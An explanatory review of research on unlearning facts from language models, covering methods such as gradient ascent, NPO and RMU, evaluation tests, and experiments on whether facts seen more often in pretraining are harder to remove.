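# How often a fact appeared in pretraining and how hard it is to unlearn

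## What unlearning is and how its success is measured

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer holds or reveals a chosen fact, while the rest of its abilities stay intact. The fact might be that Paris is the capital of France, or it might be the birthplace of a private person whose name appears on a single web page. Most unlearning methods treat both facts the same way, although the model's training text links Paris with France an enormous number of times, in many wordings, and gives the birthplace perhaps once. The question is whether this difference in exposure count (the number of times a fact appeared in training, in any wording) makes the fact about Paris harder to remove and more likely to return afterwards.

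In *TOFU*, a widely used unlearning benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) expected rarer facts to be easier to unlearn but did not test this. They were hopeful about unlearning people who appear in the training data only a few times, but unsure what it would even mean to forget presidents and pop stars. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested the expectation experimentally in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, objecting that existing work treats "Montreal is a city in Canada" the same way as somebody's phone number.

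### Why nobody can simply delete a fact

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the model on a huge body of text and use a procedure called gradient descent to repeatedly adjust the weights slightly, making the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, chosen collection of text, such as questions with good answers.

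During pretraining, each sentence that links Paris to France slightly changes many of the model's weights, and those weights also serve other facts and skills. The fact therefore has no separate entry that can be deleted, and a change that stops the model from answering "What is the capital of France?" may not stop it from finishing the sentence "The French government, which sits in...".

The reliable way to remove a text's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, call this prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs less computation, which is to reverse the training objective on the unwanted passage for a few updates. They were motivated by privacy law, in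 particular the "right to be forgotten". Later researchers applied the idea to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

### The objective and the main methods

An unlearning run usually starts from two collections of examples. The forget set contains the facts or texts to remove, and the retain set contains facts or texts that should survive. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general problem as making one sum as small as possible:

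total loss = average forget loss + λ × average retain loss

A loss is a number that training reduces. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at producing the forget-set answers, and the retain loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the retain set. The weight λ (zero or more) sets how much the retain loss counts. Methods differ mostly in their choice of forget loss.

Gradient ascent (GA), the crudest method, raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set instead of lowering it, so the unwanted answers become less and less likely. It has no built-in stopping point, because a probability can always shrink further. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran GA on its own in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference (GD) combines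 GA on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a fix. NPO calculates the ratio of the probability the model now gives the unwanted answer to the probability it gave before unlearning, and weakens the unlearning updates as that ratio falls. Fan and colleagues' SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and uses only the answer's current probability, adjusted for the answer's length.

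These losses all act on the model's output, whereas RMU acts on its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes between input and output. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws this contrast explicitly. RMU trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random vector. A second loss term keeps the activations for retain-set text close to their original values. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that this makes the model less confident in its next token, and that the lower confidence leads it to give wrong or nonsensical answers.

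Refusal training is a simpler method, in which developers fine-tune the model to reply "I don't know" to the forget-set questions. Another method uses task vectors. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning a copy of the model on the material to be removed, then calculating the task vector, which is the change in the copy's weights, and subtracting it from the original model. When the copy was fine-tuned on toxic comments, this reduced the share of toxic text generated by GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. In the same experiment, GA reduced toxic output to zero but raised perplexity above ten billion. A forgetting score is therefore of little use without a measure of collateral damage, the loss of knowledge the model was meant to keep.

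### The ideal comparison, and why it is usually missing

Classically, a successfully unlearned model should look like one trained in the same way from the start, but without the forget set. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for attempts to match such a retrained model, and they object that much of the field measures something else.

TOFU is a benchmark in which an unlearned model can be compared with one that was never trained on the forgotten data. Its 200 authors are fictitious, with 20 questions and answers for each, so no model can have learned about them in pretraining. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (the forget set). They also fine-tune another copy of the pretrained model on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute. They compare the two models' responses on the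 forget set with a statistical test and call the p-value "forget quality". A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models. On the smallest forget set, none of their four baseline methods reached 0.05.

Comparison with the retrained model also shows when a method has gone too far. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) scored eight methods on TOFU with a composite in which a higher number means less remaining knowledge. The model trained without the forget set scored 0.31, SimNPO scored 0.32, and GD scored 0.97. A model that was never trained on facts about an author can still guess plausible answers, and GD's model showed far less knowledge than that.

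For a fact from pretraining, the reference model rarely exists. Making one would require finding every document that states or implies the fact, then repeating the whole pretraining run without those documents. Of the benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues review, TOFU and MUSE (news articles and books) include a retrained model, but RWKU (famous people) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge) do not. Dorna and colleagues note that TOFU and MUSE add the target knowledge by fine-tuning, while RWKU and WMDP target knowledge the model learned in pretraining. The best standard for comparison, a retrained model, is therefore available mainly for knowledge added after pretraining under controlled conditions. It is missing for facts like the capital of France, unless researchers pretrain small models of their own.

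Unlearning also poses a conceptual difficulty, especially for well-known facts. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates "untraining", which reverses the effect of particular examples, from "unlearning", which removes the whole concept those examples stand for. Suppose the forget set holds a hundred documents that name Paris as the French capital. A model retrained without them would still answer "Paris" because many other documents contain the fact, so a perfect untraining method should leave the answer alone. The two goals coincide when the forget set is the only page that gives a private person's birthplace. An experiment that tries to remove a famous fact from a model is aiming for unlearning, but it can be unclear how much the model should forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget the capital of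 France may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

### Suppression, removal and the tests that try to tell them apart

Without a retrained model, researchers test what the unlearned model still does. A model that stops giving an answer in tests may still hold the information in its weights, which is called suppression. Removal means that the information itself is gone. No single test can settle which has happened, though some tests are much more likely than others to make suppression look like removal.

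The most common test asks the model the forget-set questions and scores its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score depends on wording as well as correctness. One TOFU reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that wrote the same sentence ending in "Romance" would be wrong but would still match eight of the ten words. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about the fictitious authors before it was trained on them, and 0.98 after fine-tuning. Zero is therefore the wrong target, and a score near zero may only mean that the model is broken. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that outputs gibberish to every prompt. ROUGE-L is still in standard use,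 often alongside forget quality, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

Answer probability is a slightly more informative measure, because only the probabilities show when a model has switched to a wrong answer while the right one remains nearly as probable as before. Maini and colleagues adjust this probability for the length of the answer. They also compute a "truth ratio", the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one, so that the result does not depend on the exact phrase the model learned in fine-tuning.

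An easy check is to reword the question. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. Krishnan and colleagues add a true-or-false version, in which the model only has to confirm a question-and-answer pair.

Asking a model to complete the original text is a more demanding test. In one experiment, Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, unlearned facts using only questions and answers, and then gave the models the opening of a biographical sentence to finish. After refusal training, the models still completed at least 98% of the biographical details. This is one of the clearest cases of suppression in the literature, because the models had learned to say "I don't know" to a type of question while the facts remained as available as before through completion.

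Dorna and colleagues tested how reliable these scores are, using 30 models trained on TOFU's forget-set facts and 30 trained without them. They measured how well each score separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE reached 0.79 and the truth ratio 0.95, which is a reason to discount small differences in studies that report only ROUGE.

Unlearning should also preserve the model's other abilities. TOFU tests this at increasing distances from the target: the remaining fictitious authors, then real authors, then general facts about the world. When Maini and colleagues removed ten authors from Llama-2-7B with GD, scores for the other fictitious authors fell sharply, those for real authors fell less, and those for world facts hardly changed, so a study that tests only distant knowledge will understate the damage.

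A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the removed knowledge comes back. Any model can learn a fact through training, so the speed of relearning means little without a comparison. Dorna and colleagues train both the unlearned model and a model that was never exposed to the forget set on that set, then divide the never-exposed model's gain by the unlearned model's gain. A ratio near 1 suggests that the knowledge was removed, while a low ratio suggests that the unlearned model still contained it.

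### Four meanings of "harder to unlearn"

The claim that well-known facts are harder to unlearn can mean at least four things:

1. They need more steps. Researchers train until the answer has gone, by some fixed standard, and count the updates.
2. More is left over after equal steps. Researchers give frequent and rare facts the same amount of unlearning and test what survives. A well-learned fact often starts from a higher score, so it matters whether they report the remainder itself or as a share of the starting value.
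3. Equal forgetting causes more collateral damage. This requires stopping each run at the same level of forgetting, which *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* recommends for any comparison between methods, and then measuring what else the model has lost.
4. They return faster. Here the relearning test decides, whatever the scores were just after unlearning.

A fact can be hard to unlearn in one of these four senses but not in another. The capital of France might take twice as many steps to remove as an obscure birthplace, yet be no more likely to return. Or both answers might vanish after the same number of steps, with the same damage elsewhere, but only the capital might come back after a little further training. A study's choice of test and stopping point can determine which of these differences it can detect. Studies of exposure disagree partly because they measure different senses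 of difficulty, so each result below needs to be interpreted according to the sense tested.

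## How often a fact was seen, and how repetition fixes it in a model

To test any of these four senses of difficulty, researchers need to know how often each fact appeared in the model's training text. Developers do not normally record these counts, so researchers reconstruct them by searching the text, which is possible only if the developer has published it. The main example is Dolma, the open text corpus used to train the OLMo language models. Version 1.7 contains about 2.6 trillion tokens, far too many to scan in full for every query.

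### Counting a fact in an open corpus

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) present a search engine of the same name that can count how often a phrase appears in 5 trillion tokens of open text. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All the positions where "University of Washington" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. To count the phrase, the program finds the first and last of these entries and subtracts their places in the list. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on 1.4 trillion tokens, however long or common the phrase.

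A fact is harder to count than a phrase because writers can state it in many ways. Researchers therefore count passages in which the subject and the answer occur close together. Krishnan and colleagues did this for countries and their capitals in Dolma, OLMo's pretraining data, with a limit of 200 tokens. France and Paris occurred together 18,399,078 times, about 415 times as often as Aruba and Oranjestad, which occurred together 44,341 times.

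A search for documents that contain a fact has to include both the subject and the answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, also tried counting documents that mention only the subject or only the answer. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, these simpler counts no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

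### Where the counts go wrong

Very large counts are often estimates. According to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram's public interface, a search for two terms switches to sampling once either term has more than 50,000 matches. Users can raise this limit to 500,000, which is still far below the figure for France and Paris. The documentation warns that sampling can return zero even for a pair as ordinary as "birds" and "oil".

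Alternative names cause larger errors. One of Krishnan and colleagues' book questions is about "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice". Most people who write about the play just call it "Othello", and the full title occurs near Shakespeare's name only 128 times, so the play landed in the low-count group, beside a young-adult novel with 112 matches. The same counts put Colombia and Bogotá (488,553) almost level with Fiji and Suva (488,433), perhaps because much English text spells the city "Bogota", without the accent. An exact search also misses paraphrases such as "the French capital, on the Seine", which contains neither "France" nor "Paris".

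Other passages contain both names but do not state the fact. "Jesus" and "Mary" occur together about nine million times in Dolma, and some of those passages must concern Mary Magdalene. Kandpal and colleagues counted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a trivia question. They used entity linking, in which software maps different names for the same thing to one identifier. This handles aliases better than an exact search, but it took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. To see how often the matching documents were useful, they checked one by hand for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% were no help.

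Copied text inflates co-occurrence counts. A press release reprinted by a thousand websites adds a thousand to the count, just as a thousand independent articles would. Searches for exact copies undercount repetition because they miss copies with small changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of repeated passages in The Pile, another open corpus, also had at least one near-copy, with no more than four tokens changed. For a tenth of the passages, the near-copies were as numerous as the exact ones.

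Near-copies add to what a model remembers. Shilov and colleagues inserted artificial 100-token passages into books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the result. They then scored how well the model's predictions separated these passages from similar unseen ones, where 0.5 is chance. Ten exact copies gave 0.90 and a single copy gave 0.59. When the copies differed from the original by four tokens, the score was still 0.87, and with 32 tokens changed it was 0.68. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, a later study of larger models, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye estimate that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much as an exact one.

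A search counts how often a fact appears in one copy of the corpus, but training may go through the corpus several times or repeat a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore distinguish exposures to a fact from passes through the data. They suggest that a single pass through Wikipedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and a single pass through Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, a million times.

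A twofold error in the counts hardly matters when an experiment compares groups whose typical counts differ a hundredfold, as the one by Krishnan and colleagues did. It matters more when researchers try to draw a smooth curve of difficulty against exposure. A case like Othello can even put a fact in the wrong group.

### Stand-ins for a closed corpus

Most developers keep their training text private, so researchers have to use a fact's popularity as a stand-in for how often it appeared there. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the average monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) adds up the Wikipedia links recorded for the subject and the answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It reports a correlation of about 81% between this score and a language model's ratings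 of how prominent each fact is.

Page views are an imperfect measure of how often a model saw a fact in pretraining, because they reflect what people read rather than what they write. A score based on the subject's page views also gives every fact about France the same value, whether the fact is its capital or the length of its coastline. Such scores can't be converted into a number of encounters, so researchers can use them to rank facts but not to show that a model saw one fact ten times as often as another.

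Large text collections tend to be similar in which facts they mention most often. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents for the same trivia questions in five corpora. The question rankings from the four web-based corpora correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with one another, and at 0.87 to 0.91 with the ranking from Wikipedia alone. For a model with private training data, a count from an open corpus may therefore be a better stand-in than page views, at least for general knowledge of this kind.

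### Recall rises with the number of documents

Kandpal and colleagues used their counts to show how much recall depends on exposure. They tested BLOOM, a family of models with a published training corpus, on trivia questions. The largest version, with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents in the corpus, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. These models date from 2022, but the method of comparing recall with document counts can also be applied to newer ones.

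Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They looked at how well people answered a second set of questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in the models.

They also tested this more directly by training a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus and picking 100 questions from each range of document counts. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the first had mostly failed to learn those facts.

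The second model is, in effect, the retrained reference model that unlearning research usually lacks. The experiment also reveals a problem with comparing frequent and rare facts, since a model cannot unlearn what it never learned. This problem was large in Borisiuk and colleagues' page-view study. Before any fine-tuning or unlearning, the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 0.536 on ROUGE-L for the most popular facts and only 0.051 for the rarest. The version with 1 billion weights scored only 0.099 even on the most popular facts.

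### What happens at each encounter

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed how a fact builds up during training, one update at a time, which final recall does not show. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo from saved checkpoints, using its original data, and inserted short passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 updates, either in identical words or reworded each time. Throughout, they tracked the log probability of a key phrase, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct words.

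The log probability jumped after each encounter and then sank until the next one. Over ten encounters the gains accumulated, because the model had not lost all of one gain before the next arrived. Chang and colleagues measured the share of the total gain that remained after the last encounter, and found that it followed a simple rule:

share lost between update t₁ and update t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

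The share lost depends on the ratio of the two times, so the model loses as much between updates 100 and 200 as between updates 500 and 1,000. Forgetting therefore slows over time. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the relation they fit is logarithmic. The constant a sets the speed of forgetting. For memory of the exact sentence in the 7-billion-weight model, partway through its pretraining, a was 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after reworded ones. Identical copies produced larger jumps but faster forgetting, and by the end of the experiment the gains from identical and reworded copies were about the same.

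Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from these curves. If a fact appears so rarely that the model loses each gain before the next encounter, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. They extrapolated this threshold from fitted lines and did not observe it directly. If it exists, the spacing of encounters matters as well as their number. A total count from infini-gram cannot distinguish a fact that appears steadily throughout training from one that appears in a single burst.

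The size of the jump did not depend on how much pretraining the model had already had. A checkpoint that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each encounter than one that had seen 170 billion. This suggests that longer training strengthens a fact by adding encounters, not by making the model learn more from each one. Model size did make a difference, as the model with 7 billion weights gained more per encounter than the one with 1 billion.

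More recent work suggests that competition between patterns also matters. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained very small models, with 11.5 million weights, and tracked the grammatical rule that a girl's name should be followed by the pronoun "she", as in "Sue cried because she". In one run on web text, the model applied the rule to 94% of new test sentences by update 925 but to almost none by update 3,500, although the training data still included sentences that supported it. The model's general preference for "he" had overridden the rule. On a corpus of simple children's stories, which contains far more support for the rule, the models retained it in all nine runs.

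Because the two corpora differ in many ways, Li and Sreedhar also changed the evidence within the stories, replacing "an" with "a" before vowels at different rates and testing whether the model still chose "an" correctly. Accuracy fell from 96% with no replacements to 67% when they replaced half, and to zero when they replaced all. But frequency was not the whole explanation, because adding support for the pronoun rule to the web text, at up to three times its density in the stories, did not reliably restore the rule. In Pythia, a family of public models, the loss occurred in the smaller versions and had disappeared by 410 million weights.

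A general guess could override a rare fact in the same way, for instance if a model came to name a large city as every little-known person's birthplace. This is an extrapolation, because Li and Sreedhar tested grammatical rules and the effect faded in larger models.

### How much a model can store

Exposure also affects how much knowledge a model can store in total. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this with invented biographies, each giving a person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew these details at random from known lists, so they could calculate how much information each detail carried. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, and a whole biography carries about 48, excluding the name.

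Researchers trained models of many sizes on different numbers of biographies and estimated how many bits each model had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight when they saw it 100 times. A model with 100 million weights could therefore learn the biographies of roughly four million people with 1,000 exposures to each fact, and roughly two million with 100.

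The limit for this kind of knowledge appears to be close to two bits per weight, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that even longer training may not raise it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight, from a different method that separates memorisation from generalisation. These figures describe the whole model and do not show how firmly it holds any single fact.

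How much a model learns from each exposure also depends on the rest of the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored slightly less than models trained on the facts 100 times without the useless text. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. A thousand exposures on the open web may therefore fix a fact much less firmly than a thousand in a clean synthetic experiment.

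### Reciting a text and knowing a fact

A model can complete a passage word for word, which is verbatim memorisation, and still fail to answer a question about it. Answering requires extractable knowledge, which the model can use even when the question is worded differently from the passage. Unlearning a copyrighted passage mainly means removing verbatim memorisation, while unlearning a private person's birthplace means removing both.

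Chang and colleagues tested how well a model completed a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a statement that combined information from several sentences. Each exposure to the passage helped most with the original sentence, less with the paraphrase and least with the combined statement. When the passage was worded differently each time, the gap between the original sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared.

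Models also learn to complete a text faster than they learn to answer questions about it. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people and on questions about half of those people. The models soon completed biographies with a score of almost 99%, but their answers to questions about the other half improved much more slowly and levelled off at around 80%.

Verbatim memory seems to depend more on shared strings of words than on similar meaning. In the *Nature Communications* version of their work, Shilov and de Montjoye describe memorisation as mainly syntactic rather than semantic. Paraphrases can still strengthen a fact, since Chang and colleagues saw gains from reworded passages at all three levels. But two facts with the same exposure count can leave different traces. A model trained on a thousand copies of one sentence may recite it easily but use the fact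 poorly, while a thousand different sentences could help the model apply the same fact to many kinds of question. Famous facts are usually both repeated more often and worded in more ways, and an ordinary count cannot separate repetition from variety.

### When recall stops rising

Recall plateaus after some number of exposures, partly because of how researchers measure it. If a model always gives its most probable answer, it will output "Paris" and be marked correct whether it assigns that answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.999, even though the odds are 1.5 to 1 in the first case and 999 to 1 in the second.

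Once a model answers correctly, further exposures to the fact can still raise the probability it gives that answer, even long after its test score has stopped changing. The effect weakens as the probability rises because, with the standard training loss, the direct push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 400 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.6.

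Krishnan and colleagues saw such a plateau in their small models. One group of invented people had ten times as many biographies in the training data as another. The models learned to answer questions about the first group sooner, but by the end of training they scored close to 80% on both groups, so the final scores alone hardly showed the difference in exposure.

Li and Sreedhar's experiments on children's stories show a difference that such scores can hide. The models still followed the pronoun rule in all nine runs, but how strongly they preferred "she" over "he" varied. When training cycled through a small selection of stories, "she" was on average about 11 times as probable as "he" after a girl's name. With the full collection and the same number of updates, it was about 40 times as probable. Greater variety in the text can therefore strengthen a preference even when a pass-or-fail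 test shows no change.

Redundancy could similarly grow without showing up in test scores. A model trained on encyclopaedias, news reports and travel guides that all give Paris as the capital of France may be able to reach the answer by several partly separate routes, and a single question tests only one of them. None of these training experiments counted such routes. But if they exist, two facts with identical scores before unlearning could respond very differently to an unlearning method.

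## Experiments that vary how often a fact was seen

The cleanest way to test whether extra exposures make a fact harder to unlearn is to control how often each fact appears in a model's training data, then apply the same unlearning method to frequent and rare facts. Krishnan and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind, then tested real facts in a much larger model. Earlier researchers had found that unlearning works unevenly, but they had not compared this variation with how often facts appeared in the training data.

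### Uneven forgetting

In 2022, Jang and colleagues removed passages from GPT-Neo, a family of public models trained on The Pile. In ten runs that each removed a single passage, some passages took longer to remove than others. They then compared eight kinds of text, removing eight passages at a time with ten rounds of gradient ascent. They measured extraction likelihood, a score for how much of a passage the model reproduces when given its opening. The score fell from 60% to 12% for court opinions, and to zero for six of the other seven kinds. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks dropped by 0.4 points when they removed emails and by 4.5 points when they removed patent text.

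The court opinions were hard to unlearn even though they began with one of the lowest scores. Software licences began at 76% and fell to zero, although programmers copy the standard licences into many projects. Jang and colleagues did not count copies, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it doesn't fit well with a simple rule that text with more copies is harder to unlearn.

In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) applied GA to 32 easily extracted passages until GPT-Neo predicted, on average, no more than 33% of their tokens correctly, its usual rate on text it has never seen. Scores for individual passages still varied widely, with five above 60% and eight below 10%. In further tests on sets of 16 passages, GA left an average of 4.6 outliers (above 60% or below 15%) in the model with 1.3 billion weights and 7.0 in the one with 2.7 billion.

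All 32 passages in Bărbulescu and Triantafillou's experiment were easy to extract at the start, and some survived a procedure that erased others. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou had no counts of how often each passage appeared in pretraining, which might have explained which ones survived. Krishnan and colleagues cite this work as establishing that verbatim memorisation hinders unlearning, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

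### Ten thousand invented people

Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people and wrote six-sentence biographies of them, with one sentence for each of the details that Allen-Zhu and Li used. They drew the details at random and picked each sentence from a list of 50 wordings. One sixth of the people, the frequent group, had ten biographies each, and another sixth, the rare group, had one each. Because the details are random, any consistent difference between the groups after unlearning must come from how the training data presented the facts, not from the facts themselves.

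The researchers trained four models from scratch on this collection for 100 passes. The models followed the GPT-2 design and had 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights. Before unlearning, both groups had nearly equal scores of about 80% on the questions.

Unlearning then targeted one detail at a time, such as the employer, in one of the two groups, using only questions and answers. Krishnan and colleagues compared GA, SimNPO and refusal training, each combined with ordinary training on questions about people in the retain set. The method they call GA is therefore a form of GD. After 20 passes, they tested the models by asking the questions and by supplying a biography up to the missing detail.

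Krishnan and colleagues give the fullest results for their smallest model, after using GD to unlearn employers. Scores on the questions fell well below 20% for both groups, along similar curves, so testing only the questions would have suggested that exposure made no difference. But scores on biography completion stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group. The researchers found similar results for other details, for SimNPO and at every model size.

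Frequent facts were harder to unlearn in the sense that more of them remained after the same number of steps, but they did not take noticeably longer to vanish from the answers. Exposure changed how far the forgetting spread. Training against the question also weakened the model's ability to complete the biography, but less so when the model had seen more biographies of that person.

Unlearning also reduced performance on people in neither the forget set nor the retain set, by about 25% for question answering and about 10% for biography completion. The drop was again larger in the format used for unlearning.

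Refusal training was the exception, since it left completion at 98% or more in both groups. It removed too few facts to compare which are harder to remove, so this result is not evidence for or against the claim about frequency.

### A wider gap in larger models

The gap between the two tests' results grew with model size. After unlearning with GD or SimNPO, larger models answered fewer questions about the unwanted facts than smaller models did, but completed more of the corresponding biographies. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure becomes harder as models grow.

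This seems to contradict Jang and colleagues, who called larger models "strong unlearners". To forget 32 passages, their GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights needed an average of 17.2 passes, compared with 13.8 for the 1.3 billion model and 10.8 for the 2.7 billion model. But they tested the models on the same passages they had used for unlearning. The larger models in the biography experiment also seemed to forget well on the question test, which is the nearest equivalent. Both studies can be right if larger models change their response to the trained prompt more easily while keeping more of the information behind it.

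The size trend is harder to interpret because the settings also changed with model size. Krishnan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain loss weight of 20 for the two smaller models, and a learning rate of 0.00008 and a weight of 25 for the two larger ones. The larger models therefore received smaller updates and more protection from the retain loss, which could account for some of the biographical knowledge they kept. This doesn't affect the comparison between frequent and rare people at a given size, because both groups had the same settings.

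### How rare the rare group was

Training made 100 passes over the data, so even a "rare" biography appeared at least 100 times. The true number is probably several times higher, because Krishnan and colleagues filled each 512-token training example with extra biographies picked at random. The experiment therefore compares hundreds of exposures with thousands.

The model also had ample storage. At the 48 bits per biography that Allen-Zhu and Li calculated for a similar design, 10,000 people require about half a million bits. A model with 20 million weights could hold roughly 40 times as much, even at the lower rate of one bit per weight. The model learned both groups well, so the comparison is fair, but the result cannot be extended to a birthplace that appears on one web page. Such a fact might be easier to remove than anything in this experiment, or the model might never have learned it.

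Each exposure probably also had a larger effect than it would on the open web, as Allen-Zhu and Li's tests with useless text suggest. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on web text. They inserted passages into this text up to 256 times, choosing at random which ones to repeat. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model memorised less on nearly all tasks when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion.

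The groups also differed in how varied their biographies were. Krishnan and colleagues drew new wordings for each extra biography in the frequent group, so the models read about a frequent person in about ten versions and about a rare person in one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of ten times the exposure from that of greater variety. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that variety made unlearning more effective. This suggests that variety does not explain why the frequent group was harder to unlearn, but wording may have a different effect in pretraining.

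The completion test also gave the model more information than the question did. To test the employer, Krishnan and colleagues supplied the person's name, birthday, birth city, university and subject, whereas the question supplied only the name. Wei and colleagues found that their models revealed much more about a person when the prompt included other details. The surviving 20 points therefore show that information remained in the weights, but not that an ordinary user could easily get it out.

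### Real facts in OLMo-7B

For the second part, Krishnan and colleagues used a model with 7 billion weights and a public training corpus, Dolma. They chose three kinds of fact: country capitals, book authors, and a mixed set from ZSRE, a collection of questions based on Wikipedia. They sorted the facts of each kind by how often the subject and answer occurred near each other in Dolma, and divided them into three equal groups. They then unlearned at most 100 facts from either the high-count or the low-count group, while training the model to keep the middle group.

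They tested forgetting with reworded questions and with the true-or-false check. According to the main text, the low-count group fell further on both tests in every experiment, but the claims in the plot captions are weaker for books, as the last two columns show.

| Kind of fact | Median count, low group | Median count, high group | Ratio | Low group forgotten more readily, by answers | Low group forgotten more readily, by true-or-false |
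|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 | GD, SimNPO, refusal | GD, SimNPO, refusal |
| Mixed facts | 226 | 185,913 | 823 | GD, SimNPO, refusal | GD, SimNPO, refusal |
| Books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 | GD | Refusal |

High-count facts were harder to unlearn than low-count ones. More of them remained after the same number of steps, and the model kept answering more questions about them for the same loss of general ability. Where the high-count answers did disappear, the model still scored at least 99% on the true-or-false check. Krishnan and colleagues did not run a relearning test in either part, so their work does not show whether frequent facts also return faster.

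The 99% could overstate how much knowledge survived. The pairs in the check were all correct, so a model that had forgotten the facts but tended to reply "true" would also score well. That tendency cannot easily explain why the two groups differed.

Krishnan and colleagues also divided each score by its value before unlearning. This corrects for models usually knowing less about rare subjects, but it makes the result for a poorly known group depend on fewer facts. A group that starts with 40 correct answers loses a quarter of its score when it loses ten of them, while a group that starts with 80 would have to lose twenty for the same drop.

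During the search for good settings, the model collapsed more often than it forgot effectively. The published results come from settings that worked for both groups. Even with these settings, the model became worse at answering unrelated questions, especially when given no worked examples. This damage barely showed in multiple-choice benchmark scores.

### What the real facts cannot show

Krishnan and colleagues measured exposure in OLMo but did not assign it, so frequent and rare facts may differ in other ways. This is clearest in the mixed set, where high-count questions include which continent Canada, Mozambique and Libya belong to and what brewing produces, while low-count questions include which companies published particular video games. A model that had lost the direct link between Mozambique and Africa could still work out the continent from Mozambique's neighbours, but a model that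 had forgotten who published a pinball game would have little else to infer it from.

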